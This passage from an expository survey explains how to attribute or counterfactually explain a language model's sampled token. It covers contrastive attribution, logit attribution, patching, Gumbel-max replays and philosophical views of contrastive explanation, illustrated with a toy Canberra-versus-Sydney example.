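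The toy model shows why the choice of target matters. Suppose the logits of "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "a" are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Blanking out "capital" changes them to 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and blanking out "Australia" instead changes them to 0, −2, −2.5 and 0. The erasure scores are then as follows.

| What the method scores | "capital" | "Australia" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of "Sydney" | +0.5 | +4 |
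| Log-probability of "Sydney" | −0.49 | +1.36 |
| "Sydney" against "Canberra" | −2 | +1 |
| "Sydney" against "Melbourne" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "Sydney" against "a" | +1.5 | +4 |

The word "capital" raised the logit of "Sydney" but raised that of "Canberra" much more, which made "Sydney" less likely. The log-probability of "Sydney" and its contrast with "Canberra" both show this decrease, but the logit of "Sydney" alone suggests an increase.

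### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested their methods on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs by a small error. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation should give "teenagers" a high score. The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a sentence if it ranks the right word first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on.

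Contrast improved scores on average, but lowered them in some cases. On GPT-2, for sentences in which a pronoun must match the gender of a name, it raised erasure's score from 0.764 to 0.964 and that of gradient times input from 0.468 to 0.791. Random rankings scored 0.718. In one set where a noun must agree with "this" or "these" directly before it, contrast lowered gradient times input from 0.983 to 0.603 and erasure from 0.604 to 0.363, which is worse than random. For most methods, the benefit grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The ordinary version of gradient times input tends to pick the last word, so it does well when that word is the right one.

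They also tested whether explanations help people predict a model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text, two possible next words and sometimes an explanation, and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had ranked higher. The study collected 4,000 answers on 20 pairs of easily confused words, and random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Explanations that participants called useful |
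| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations improved participants' accuracy in predicting the language model by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050 in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs. The gain was small, and the participants were few and unusually expert. Contrastive erasure had a much larger effect on how useful people found the explanations than on how well people predicted the language model.

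### Dividing the difference inside the network

Gradients and erasure treat the network as a single function. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, opened it up, using the fact that the layers of a transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) add their outputs together. The final vector h is the sum of the last input token's starting vector x₀, the outputs aₗ of the attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the outputs mₗ of the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Ignoring constants, the logit difference is therefore also a sum:

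z(A) − z(B) = (w(A) − w(B)) · (x₀ + Σ aₗ + Σ mₗ)

Multiplying out the brackets splits the difference into one contribution from each component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. In the toy model, the early layers might contribute +1.5 in favour of "Sydney" over "Canberra" and a later attention block −2.5, for a total of −1. The split is exact only if the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors inside the network, are treated as fixed.

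Attention outputs can be split further, into one part for each position the block attends to. But in the middle of the network, the vector at a position also contains information from other tokens, which earlier layers have mixed in. ALTI-Logit, a method from Ferrando and colleagues, estimates this mixing and divides the credit accordingly. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so "upon" gets 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

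They compared it with Yin and Neubig's three contrastive methods on six small models, using nine of the BLiMP sets and two further collections. They left out two BLiMP sets because many of the sentences began like "Many people have", where the model could get the verb right from either "many" or "people". The whole test has this weakness, because an explanation scores well if it picks out the word a grammarian would name, whether or not the model used that word.

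ALTI-Logit did best where the deciding word was far away. With GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.949, against 0.617 for the best of the three older methods, on sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where a misleading noun stands between the subject and the verb. The gradient norm clearly beat it on two other BLiMP sets, and on one of those ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, below the 0.599 for random rankings. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using it alongside other methods for debugging.

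Direct logit attribution also works for single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and for single rows of an MLP's weights. One row in GPT-2 raised singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", and another did the opposite after "these" or "those". Given "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should write "Evelyn" rather than "Lee". In sentences like this, some late heads of GPT-2 Small raise the right name relative to the wrong one, and others lower it. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found these heads by intervening in the network, so two quite different methods identify the same heads.

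### Patching

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. An early component may contribute nothing to the final difference itself and still matter because later components depend on its output. Causal patching can detect this. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's internal values from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves toward that of the first. With d as the logit difference, the usual score is

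(d after patching − d on the second prompt) / (d on the first prompt − d on the second prompt)

Suppose the logit for "Canberra" is 1 higher than the logit for "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" and 2 lower after "The largest city in Australia is". If patching one head from the first run into the second moves the difference from −2 to −0.5, that head restores 1.5 of the 3-logit gap between the runs, for a score of 0.5.

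The logit difference is useful because it registers changes that barely affect a probability near 0 or 1. At temperature 1, increasing it by 1 always multiplies the odds of one token against the other by 2.72. But it misses the effect of a patch that raises "Melbourne" above both cities without changing the difference between them.

The main practical difficulty is finding the second prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such pairs give strong causal control but are hard to build for failures in real use.

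### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces influence from the input through the layers to the output. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs with transcoders, extra networks that stand in for parts of the model and represent their computation as features a person can try to interpret. Tan and colleagues regard the graphs as detailed but demanding. The graphs usually cover only short prompts, take considerable expertise to read, and need a new set of transcoders for each model.

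Tan and colleagues built simpler graphs without transcoders. Their method takes the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct one and divides it among the vectors in each earlier layer, working back to the input. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tool-use tasks. The tool-use tasks averaged more than 12,000 input tokens.

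To find the wrong token, the researchers had four language models each propose where the output first went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil had to put the model back on a correct path when substituted for the wrong token. Its logit also had to be more than 1 below the wrong token's, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift logits by about 0.5. Only about a fifth of the failures met all these conditions, and the researchers applied their method to those alone.

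In three of the four benchmarks, the scores of the input words were enough to show a likely cause for most of these cases. For example, when a prompt forbade commas, Qwen3-0.6B wrote one where " and" would have been acceptable, and the word "commas" in the instruction did not noticeably count against it. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against the comma. Across the failures in following instructions, most logit differences moved toward the correct token in the larger models, and the instruction words began to count against the error.

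One prompt told the model to repeat the request and then give names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets, with a logit lead of 5.25. The input scores didn't help explain this choice because both options had strong support in the input. The graph helped by showing that support for the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and briefly overtook support for "First", but several later layers added more to "First".

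In mathematics, many cases stayed unexplained even with the graph. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", the model wrote 0 where the next digit should have been 1, and knowing which input words mattered doesn't reveal how the calculation failed. Two of the researchers also judged by hand whether each explanation made sense, and they may have been too generous. In a separate, more convincing check, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token, which shows that the scores identify words that affect the choice.

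### Why Sydney rather than Canberra?

Tan and colleagues used greedy decoding, so every wrong token they studied had the highest logit. "Sydney" would not have been among them, because its logit was 1 below that of "Canberra". Any method that divides up this difference must produce contributions that favour "Canberra" overall. In the erasure example, "Australia" narrowed the gap from 2 to 1 and raised the odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra" from 0.14 to 0.37. This explains why "Sydney" had a reasonable chance of being sampled, but not why it was sampled instead of "Canberra".

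On David Lewis's view, nothing could explain why the model produced one token rather than another if the draw was truly a matter of chance. Percival (1999) recounts in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that Lewis separated plain questions ("why did this happen?") from contrastive ones ("why did this happen rather than that?"). The causes of a chance event can answer the plain question, but an answer to the contrastive question has to cite something that would have been different if the other outcome had occurred. If the model had sampled "Canberra" instead, everything up to the draw would have been the same.

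Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. If causes can explain a chance event at all, he argues, they can also explain why it happened rather than something else. In Sober's account of his test, a factor X is relevant to "why A rather than B?" if it changes the probability of A given that either A or B occurs:

P(A | X, and A or B) ≠ P(A | A or B)

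Conditioning on "A or B" removes every other token, just as taking the odds does. For a language model, Hitchcock's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), which depends only on the logit difference d and the temperature T. Contrastive attribution therefore measures the kind of relevance he has in mind. Between the two cities, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.269 with the full prompt, 0.119 with "Australia" blanked out and 0.731 with "capital" blanked out. Both words are relevant by this test because blanking out either one changes the probability, although "capital" lowered it for the token that was sampled.

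Sober objects that a relevant factor may still fail to explain the result. On his account, a cause explains why A happened rather than B only if it makes A more probable than B. A coin's bias toward tails doesn't explain why it landed heads. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and 80% are red, the urn's contents explain why someone drew a red ball rather than a green one, but not why someone drew a green ball rather than a red one. They do explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, since the urn contains no purple balls.

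A top-p of 0.9 removes "a" but none of the cities. In this case, the three positions imply different answers about whether the prompt, logits and settings can explain the outcome.

| Outcome to explain | Lewis | Hitchcock | Sober |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" | No | Yes | No |
| "Sydney" rather than "Melbourne" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney" rather than "a" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

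Sober's position awkwardly treats runs differently even when they differ only in the random number. In 1,000 runs with neutral settings, the toy model would write "Canberra" about 644 times and "Sydney" about 237 times. The same logits would explain "Canberra rather than Sydney" in all the Canberra runs, but would not explain "Sydney rather than Canberra" in any of the Sydney runs. Lewis treats both kinds of run alike. Sober's rule does prevent the mistake of presenting the words that helped "Sydney" as the reason it beat a token with a higher logit. But Hitchcock's test is the better guide to what an attribution score means, as long as the score counts as an explanation of the odds.

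All of this assumes that the explanation leaves out the random number. Including it completely explains why the model produced one token rather than another. For instance, a random number of 0.7 falls in the interval assigned to "Sydney", so "Sydney" is chosen over any other token. Sober holds that a true deterministic account explains every contrast of this kind, but none of the attribution methods includes the random number.

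### Choosing the foil

Changing the foil can turn a true explanation into a false one. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example of Adam, whose hunger may explain why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, in the toy model, the word "capital" counts strongly against "Sydney" when the foil is "Canberra" but in favour of it when the foil is "Melbourne" or "a". Someone who wanted to blame or excuse a particular word in the prompt could often find a foil that did so, which is a good reason to state the foil along with the scores.

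Some foils produce similar explanations. Yin and Neubig explained common words against each of 10,000 foils, using 500 sentences per word, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. For "page", one group was almost entirely plural nouns. For "black", colours formed one group and nationalities another. An explanation of "he" against "she" therefore probably holds for "he" against "her", but is weak evidence about "he" against "they".

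They found the same effect in translation from English to French. A model translated "your" as the formal "votre". Without a foil, only words of the English sentence stood out, and these don't determine the level of politeness. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the question became why the model chose the formal word, and the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", already in the translation, stood out as well.

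The foil should normally be a token that the decoder could have drawn. If top-p has removed "a", the cutoff explains why "a" didn't appear, and the words that lowered its logit matter only because they put it below the cutoff. For an error, the most useful foil is usually one that leads to a correct answer, which is the rule Tan and colleagues applied. But a single token doesn't always identify an answer. In the toy model, "a" might begin "a planned city called Canberra", so comparing "Sydney" with "a" may mean comparing a wrong answer with the start of a right one. Many failures also build up over several steps, and no single token substitution would repair the text. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps in such cases.

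## The view that the conditions should change and the randomness stay

On a third view, explaining a sampled token means working out what the same run would have produced under different conditions. The method is to change the prompt, the model or an earlier token, keep the random numbers of the original run, and run the model again. The result is a same-noise counterfactual. For example, if the toy model has drawn "Sydney", this method can show whether the same run would still have produced "Sydney" without the word "capital" in the prompt. Contrastive attribution can't show this because it leaves out the random number.

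### Forcing a token and generating again

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Questions of association are about what tends to occur together, such as how often answers that call Sydney the capital also mention the harbour. Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone changes something, such as how often the model mentions the harbour after a user types "Sydney" into its answer. Counterfactual questions are about a single case that has already happened, such as whether an answer that named Sydney and then mentioned the harbour would still have mentioned it if the model had produced "Canberra" instead.

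Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complain that research on language models often uses "intervention" and "counterfactual" loosely. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" and letting the model continue is only an intervention. The new continuation uses new random numbers, so it may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the replaced word.

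*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone cuts the answer off after "blue" and restarts the model with new random numbers, it may thank the user for asking instead, although no word has changed. So if the model thanks the user after "blue" is replaced with "purple", the replacement may not be the reason. Many such restarts show how "purple" changes the distribution of continuations, but none shows what the original run would have produced with "purple".

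Answering the counterfactual question takes a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and independent noise. For a language model, two equations at each step i are enough:

- distribution: dᵢ = f(text so far)
- token: tᵢ = g(dᵢ, uᵢ)

The function f is the network, g is the sampler, and uᵢ is the sampling noise. The prompt and the noise values together determine the whole text. To answer a counterfactual question, one changes a single item, keeps every uᵢ fixed, and recomputes everything that follows.

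The probabilities alone don't determine g, because different samplers can draw tokens with identical probabilities and still respond differently to a change. Both groups chose Gumbel-max sampling. (Whether that choice is justified is a separate dispute.)

### Gumbel-max sampling

A Gumbel-max sampler gives each token in the vocabulary its own random number, g(v) = −ln(−ln U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds this number to the token's logit, divided by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

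token = the v with the largest z(v)/T + g(v)

Suppose the noise in the "Sydney" run was 0.2 for "Canberra", 1.5 for "Sydney", 0.4 for "Melbourne" and −0.3 for "a". The table shows the totals in the original run and after three changes, with the same noise throughout. The changes to the prompt use the logits from the erasure example.

| Conditions | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | a | Token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
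| Original run | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | −0.3 | Sydney |
| "capital" blanked out | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | Sydney |
| "Australia" blanked out | 0.2 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.3 | Canberra |
| Temperature 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | Canberra |

This run would have produced "Sydney" without the word "capital", but not without the word "Australia" and not at a temperature of 0.5.

The method is only useful if it draws tokens with the right probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues include the standard proof that it does. At temperature 1, the probability that the total for a token w is below some value x is exp(−exp(z(w) − x)). Token v wins if its total is x and every other total is below x. Multiplying these probabilities together and adding up over all values of x gives

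P(v wins) = ∫ exp(z(v) − x) · exp(−S · exp(−x)) dx, where S = Σ exp(z(w))

Substituting u = exp(−x) turns this into

P(v wins) = exp(z(v)) · ∫₀^∞ exp(−S · u) du = exp(z(v)) / S

which is the softmax probability. The noise therefore changes nothing about how often each token comes out. It only records what the sampler would have done with other logits.

### Replaying a run

The algorithm by Chatzi and colleagues requires little beyond ordinary generation. It stores the internal state of the random number generator before each draw, which takes 16 integers in PyTorch, and recreates the noise from that state when needed. Storing the noise itself would take one number per vocabulary token at every step.

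To replay a run with one token changed, the algorithm copies the original text up to that token and adds the replacement. At each later step, it runs the network on the new text, restores the generator's state from the same step of the original run to recreate the noise, and takes the token with the highest total. It stops when the model produces its end marker or reaches the length limit.

Restarting the random number generator with the original seed doesn't reproduce the same randomness for a continuation from the middle of a text, because the continuation needs the random numbers from the middle of the original run.

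The algorithm matches noise to positions in the text, which limits how long a replay stays close to the original. If the new text uses one more token than the old one to express the same thing, every later token is sampled with noise from a neighbouring position, so the rest of the replay is in effect a fresh draw.

### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler drew token v when the probabilities were p, and a change turns them into p′. The outcome may then switch to another token w only if

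p′(w) / p(w) > p′(v) / p(v)

In words, the probability of w must have grown by a larger factor than that of v, or shrunk by less.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and the sampler draws "A". A change then raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3. Counterfactual stability requires the replay to give "A" again, because the change only made "A" more likely. A fresh draw would give "B" 30% of the time. If the sampler had originally drawn "B", the replay would switch to "A" in a quarter of cases.

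It is easy to see why Gumbel-max sampling has this property. If v won the original draw, then z(v) + g(v) was at least z(w) + g(w). If w wins after the change, z′(w) + g(w) is greater than z′(v) + g(v). Combining the two removes the noise:

z′(w) − z(w) > z′(v) − z(v)

So the logit of w must have risen more than the logit of v did, which is equivalent to the condition on probabilities.

With top-k or top-p, the sampler compares totals only among the tokens that survive truncation. Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee then no longer holds in general. After a small change, a token that the cutoff had excluded can become eligible and be chosen because its noise was already high.

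### Inferring noise that nobody stored

Most texts come without any record of the generator's state. Ravfogel and colleagues deal with these by working backwards from the text, a method they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The word "Sydney" in an output shows that its total was the highest, but many sets of noise values would have had that result. The method draws one of these sets at random, with the correct probabilities. At each position of the text, it

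1. draws the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z(w)), which is 3.44 in the toy model
2. draws a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total
3. subtracts each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

If the counterfactual text is longer than the original, the method uses new noise for the extra tokens. The method needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't work with hosted models that return only the top few.

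Repeating the procedure gives different noise each time, so the answer is a set of probabilities rather than a single token. For the toy model, these probabilities can be calculated exactly.

| Change | Method | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "capital" blanked out | Fresh draw | 0.143 | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| "capital" blanked out | Same noise, given "Sydney" | 0 | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.098 |
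| "Australia" blanked out | Fresh draw | 0.451 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.451 |
| "Australia" blanked out | Same noise, given "Sydney" | 0.178 | 0.258 | 0.006 | 0.558 |

Of the runs that produced "Sydney", 86% would still have done so without the word "capital" in the prompt, and none would have produced "Canberra" instead. Only 26% would still have produced "Sydney" without the word "Australia". Averaged over every token the original run might have drawn, rather than only "Sydney", counterfactuals that reuse the original noise have the same probabilities as fresh draws.

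### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues first tried their algorithm on a story. At a temperature of 0.9, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote about Captain Lyra, who seeks an island that grants one wish. She finds gold there, sees the island fade when she touches it, and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest.

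With new noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words and became a tale about a goddess and eternal youth. With the old noise, it repeated the original word for word for more than a sentence, until the captain sees the island. Then Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, and he comes back to her. So, at least in this run, the sad ending of the original depended on the captain's name.

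Other small changes had effects of very different sizes. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story. Renaming the ship brought in a rival captain who defeats Lyra. Replacing "sea" with "blue" gave her a happy ending. A ship's name gives little reason for a rival to appear, so these stories are better evidence of how easily a small change can alter the rest of a long text than of what the model associates with a name.

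A larger test used 2,000 questions from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 cases for each model. They measured the length-adjusted edit distance between the old and new continuations, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, continuations generated with the old noise were closer to the original than those generated with fresh noise. The same was true with top-k and top-p, which lack the guarantee.

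On Llama, the researchers also tried inverse-transform sampling, which lays the probabilities end to end and doesn't satisfy counterfactual stability. Its continuations were less similar to the originals than Gumbel-max's were, but still more similar than fresh draws, so reusing the noise has some effect under either sampler. But similarity alone doesn't show that a replay is correct, because counterfactual stability favours the original token by design.

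### Invented people

The same researchers used replays to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people, with sex near the start of each record and income near the end. After removing people with no income, they had 114 from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the record.

The replay can start right after the changed word, so that occupation and marital status can change as well. The difference in income is then the total effect of sex. The researchers can instead hold everything else before the income fixed, in which case the difference is the direct effect.

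Most of the men in Llama's records would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person to person. The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect. A replay compares each person with another version of the same person, which removes much of the variation between people.

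Ministral would also have given Asian Americans less education if they had belonged to another race, and would have moved some of them from technical occupations to the humanities if they had been Black. These findings describe associations in two small models and rest on few records. But they illustrate a use of the method, since a question about one person's record is counterfactual.

### Side effects of editing a model

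The condition that changes can also be the network itself. Ravfogel and colleagues used this approach to test methods that are supposed to alter one thing about a model and leave the rest alone. One of these, MEMIT, rewrites a fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. They used it on GPT-2 XL to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and, in a second edited model, to change the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand.

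Each original model generated continuations of up to 25 tokens from the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it in the edited model. With the same noise, an unedited model would reproduce its own text exactly, so every difference comes from the edit, whereas two fresh draws would differ even without an edit.

Few of the sentences were about museums or koalas, so a perfect edit would have changed almost none of them. MEMIT, the most precise method in the comparison, changed them by an edit distance of 10–15%. The other methods steered the network's internal vectors or trained the whole model to follow instructions. In one example, the koala edit changed the location GPT-2 XL gave for a species from south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America to south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy.

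The researchers also collected 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactual versions and still in Paris in the other 45.4%. Other details changed along with the city. In one text, a Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, while in its counterfactual version Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

The 45.4% probably understates the edit's effect. Noise inferred from a text that says "Paris" favours "Paris", just as noise inferred from "Sydney" raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.061 to 0.258 in the toy model. Fresh draws would better measure how often the edited model gets the new location right.

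### Giving two models the same luck

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to comparisons between models. If two identical models answer the same questions with separate noise, one will usually score higher by luck, and it takes many answers to establish that they are equally good. With shared noise, they give the same answers every time. Because both models start from the same prompt, running them with the same seed is enough to share the noise.

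For models that are not identical, sharing the noise doesn't change the expected difference between their scores, but it can make the estimate less variable. With R₁ and R₂ as the scores of the two models,

Var(difference, separate noise) = Var(difference, shared noise) + 2 · Cov(R₁, R₂ with shared noise)

Suppose each question has two possible answers and two models choose the right one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and counterfactual stability, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the scores differ only 10% of the time. The variance is then 0.09, and estimating the difference with the same precision takes a fifth as many answers.

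The saving is smaller for real models. On multiple-choice questions in college computer science, comparing Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to within about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, such as compressed versions of the same one, but there was essentially no saving for very different models. The method also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, because it assigns the noise to individual tokens.

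Shared noise had a more surprising effect on win-rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions and could declare a tie. With separate noise, Llama 8B and a version of it compressed to 8 bits had average win-rates of 0.386 and 0.383, too close to rank one above the other. With shared noise, the win-rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original model ranked first alone.

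Corvelo Benz and colleagues also construct a case in which the ranking changes even with unlimited data. Three models answer two questions, and each question has one answer that the judge prefers.

| Model | Chance of preferred answer, question 1 | Chance of preferred answer, question 2 | Win-rate, separate noise | Win-rate, shared noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
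| Second | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

The first model comes last with separate noise and first with shared noise. The researchers take such reversals as a sign that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness. But in this example the ranking changes because shared noise produces more ties, and a tie adds nothing to either model's win-rate. Subtracting losses from wins ranks the first model first, the third model second and the second model last, even without shared noise. That is also the order of their average chances of giving the preferred answer.

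### When the same noise keeps the wrong thing

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that holding each token's noise fixed can preserve the wrong thing. They are concerned with agents, systems in which a model's output is an action. In their example, a player in a text adventure meets a bear, and the model picks option 2, which is to hide. If the player had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion. The old noise favours the token "2", so the replay makes a cautious player more likely to be reckless.

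The toy model has the same problem if its prompt lists numbered options. Suppose option 1 is Canberra, option 2 is Sydney, and the model answers "2". If someone swaps the two cities, the original noise still favours "2", which now means Canberra.

Their alternative, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable Y for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. The method infers the noise behind Y instead of the noise behind the tokens, and uses it to work out how likely each value of Y is in the new situation s′. It then weights each possible action a′ by how well it fits a value y′:

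P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | a′, s′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

Suppose the model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 against the lion with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the player would certainly have stayed cautious, the new probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A person or another language model can define the categories. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so it also works with hosted models, though it may need many samples.

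Pona and colleagues compared their method with that of Ravfogel and colleagues. In one test, they steered GPT-2 XL's internal vectors to turn biographies of men into biographies of women, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In another, they replaced the last token of the prompt for a Reddit comment and checked whether the comment's emotion stayed the same. The table gives the share of cases in which the profession or emotion changed.

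| Test | Model | Token-level noise | Abstract counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profession in 250 biographies | GPT-2 XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | GPT-2 XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 5% |

One original biography described a journalist. The token-level version made her a lawyer who later edits a column, while the abstract version kept her a reporter. The abstract version's advantage was smaller when a language model chose the categories for the Reddit comments. On Llama-3.2-1B, the category changed in 41% of cases with the abstract version, compared with 67% with token-level noise.

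These tests favour the new method, because they measure whether a category stays the same and the method selects outputs by that category. If steering a model towards women's biographies makes it write about different professions, a method that holds the profession fixed will hide this side effect, which is what Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to find. The bear and lion example is more persuasive, because an option number has no fixed meaning, so keeping the noise attached to it serves no purpose. But the abstract method no longer replays the run. It discards the noise that determined the words and samples new words, so it shows what a similar choice would look like in the new situation, not which tokens this run would have produced.

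## The view that a counterfactual output is a fresh draw

A fourth view does not reuse the original noise. To find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt with new random numbers. Beckers (2025) defends this view in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* and calls it the simple semantics. In his example, a user asks a model for its favourite colour, and it answers "Blue". To find out what it might have said about its favourite food, the user can ask it that question.

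Write x and y for the actual prompt and output, and x* and y* for the alternatives. The claim is then

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The left side is the probability that the output would have been y* if the prompt had been x*, given what actually happened. The right side doesn't contain x or y, so the actual run gives no information about what the output would have been under x*. With "capital" blanked out, the toy model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.387. On this view, 0.387 is also the chance that the model would have answered "Sydney" without that word, whether the original run produced "Sydney" or "Canberra".

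The method works on any hosted model, since it only requires running the model more times. It suits questions with few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Long texts are harder, because no practical number of runs can estimate the probability of each possible text.

### Counterfactuals without hidden noise

Beckers's view grew out of a dispute about causal models. In Pearl's structural models, the unobserved noise variables give every counterfactual question exactly one answer. The statistician Philip Dawid objected that these variables often correspond to nothing in the world, and that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid about the variables but thinks, like Pearl, that counterfactuals are still meaningful.

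As an alternative, Beckers (2024) proposes nondeterministic causal models, in which a variable's causes may determine only the probability of each of its values. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* illustrates this with a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. A deterministic model has to include a fact about whether treatment would have cured her, while a nondeterministic model can allow that she might or might not have recovered with treatment.

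In this model, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes, or parents, keep theirs. If any parent's value is different, the variable has its ordinary probabilities given the parents' new values. Suppose Alice flips a coin and it lands heads. If nothing had been different, that flip would still have landed heads, although her next flip may land tails.

### The literal and idealised readings

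Whether this framework suits language models depends on how one describes the sampler. On what Beckers calls the literal reading, a model is a deterministic program whose pseudo-random generator starts from a seed, such as the time of day. On the idealised reading, each token is a truly random draw from its distribution, and the software that imitates randomness is irrelevant.

Beckers argues against the literal reading by supposing that the software takes its seed from the clock. A user sends a prompt on Tuesday, gets an answer, and asks what the most likely output would have been with a different prompt. The user then asks what it would have been if the day had also been Wednesday. On the literal reading, the two questions can have entirely different answers, although the day has nothing to do with the prompt or what the model learned. On the idealised reading, they have the same answer.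 He adds that computer scientists normally give programs that use random numbers the idealised reading.

The example shows that a literal answer is of little use beyond one execution, but it doesn't show that the answer is false. Someone who wants to know what Tuesday's run would have produced has a good reason to keep the day fixed. The fresh-draw view is also in tension with Beckers's restriction of his theory to causally complete models, which leave out no cause that could still affect their variables. He gives computer programs, including AI systems, as examples. But the state of the generator is a cause of every sampled token. A model that omits it is complete only if the draw is truly random, so the fresh-draw view depends on accepting the idealised reading.

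### The theorem and its limits

Beckers proves that a language model represented as a nondeterministic causal model satisfies the simple semantics for every changed prompt. The parents of each generated token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt. The proof has four steps:

1. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it.
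2. The actual run fixes a token's value only if all of that token's parents have their actual values.
3. Every generated token has the prompt among its parents, so after any change to the prompt, no generated token has its actual parents.
4. Every token therefore keeps its ordinary probability, and the product is the same as in a fresh run.

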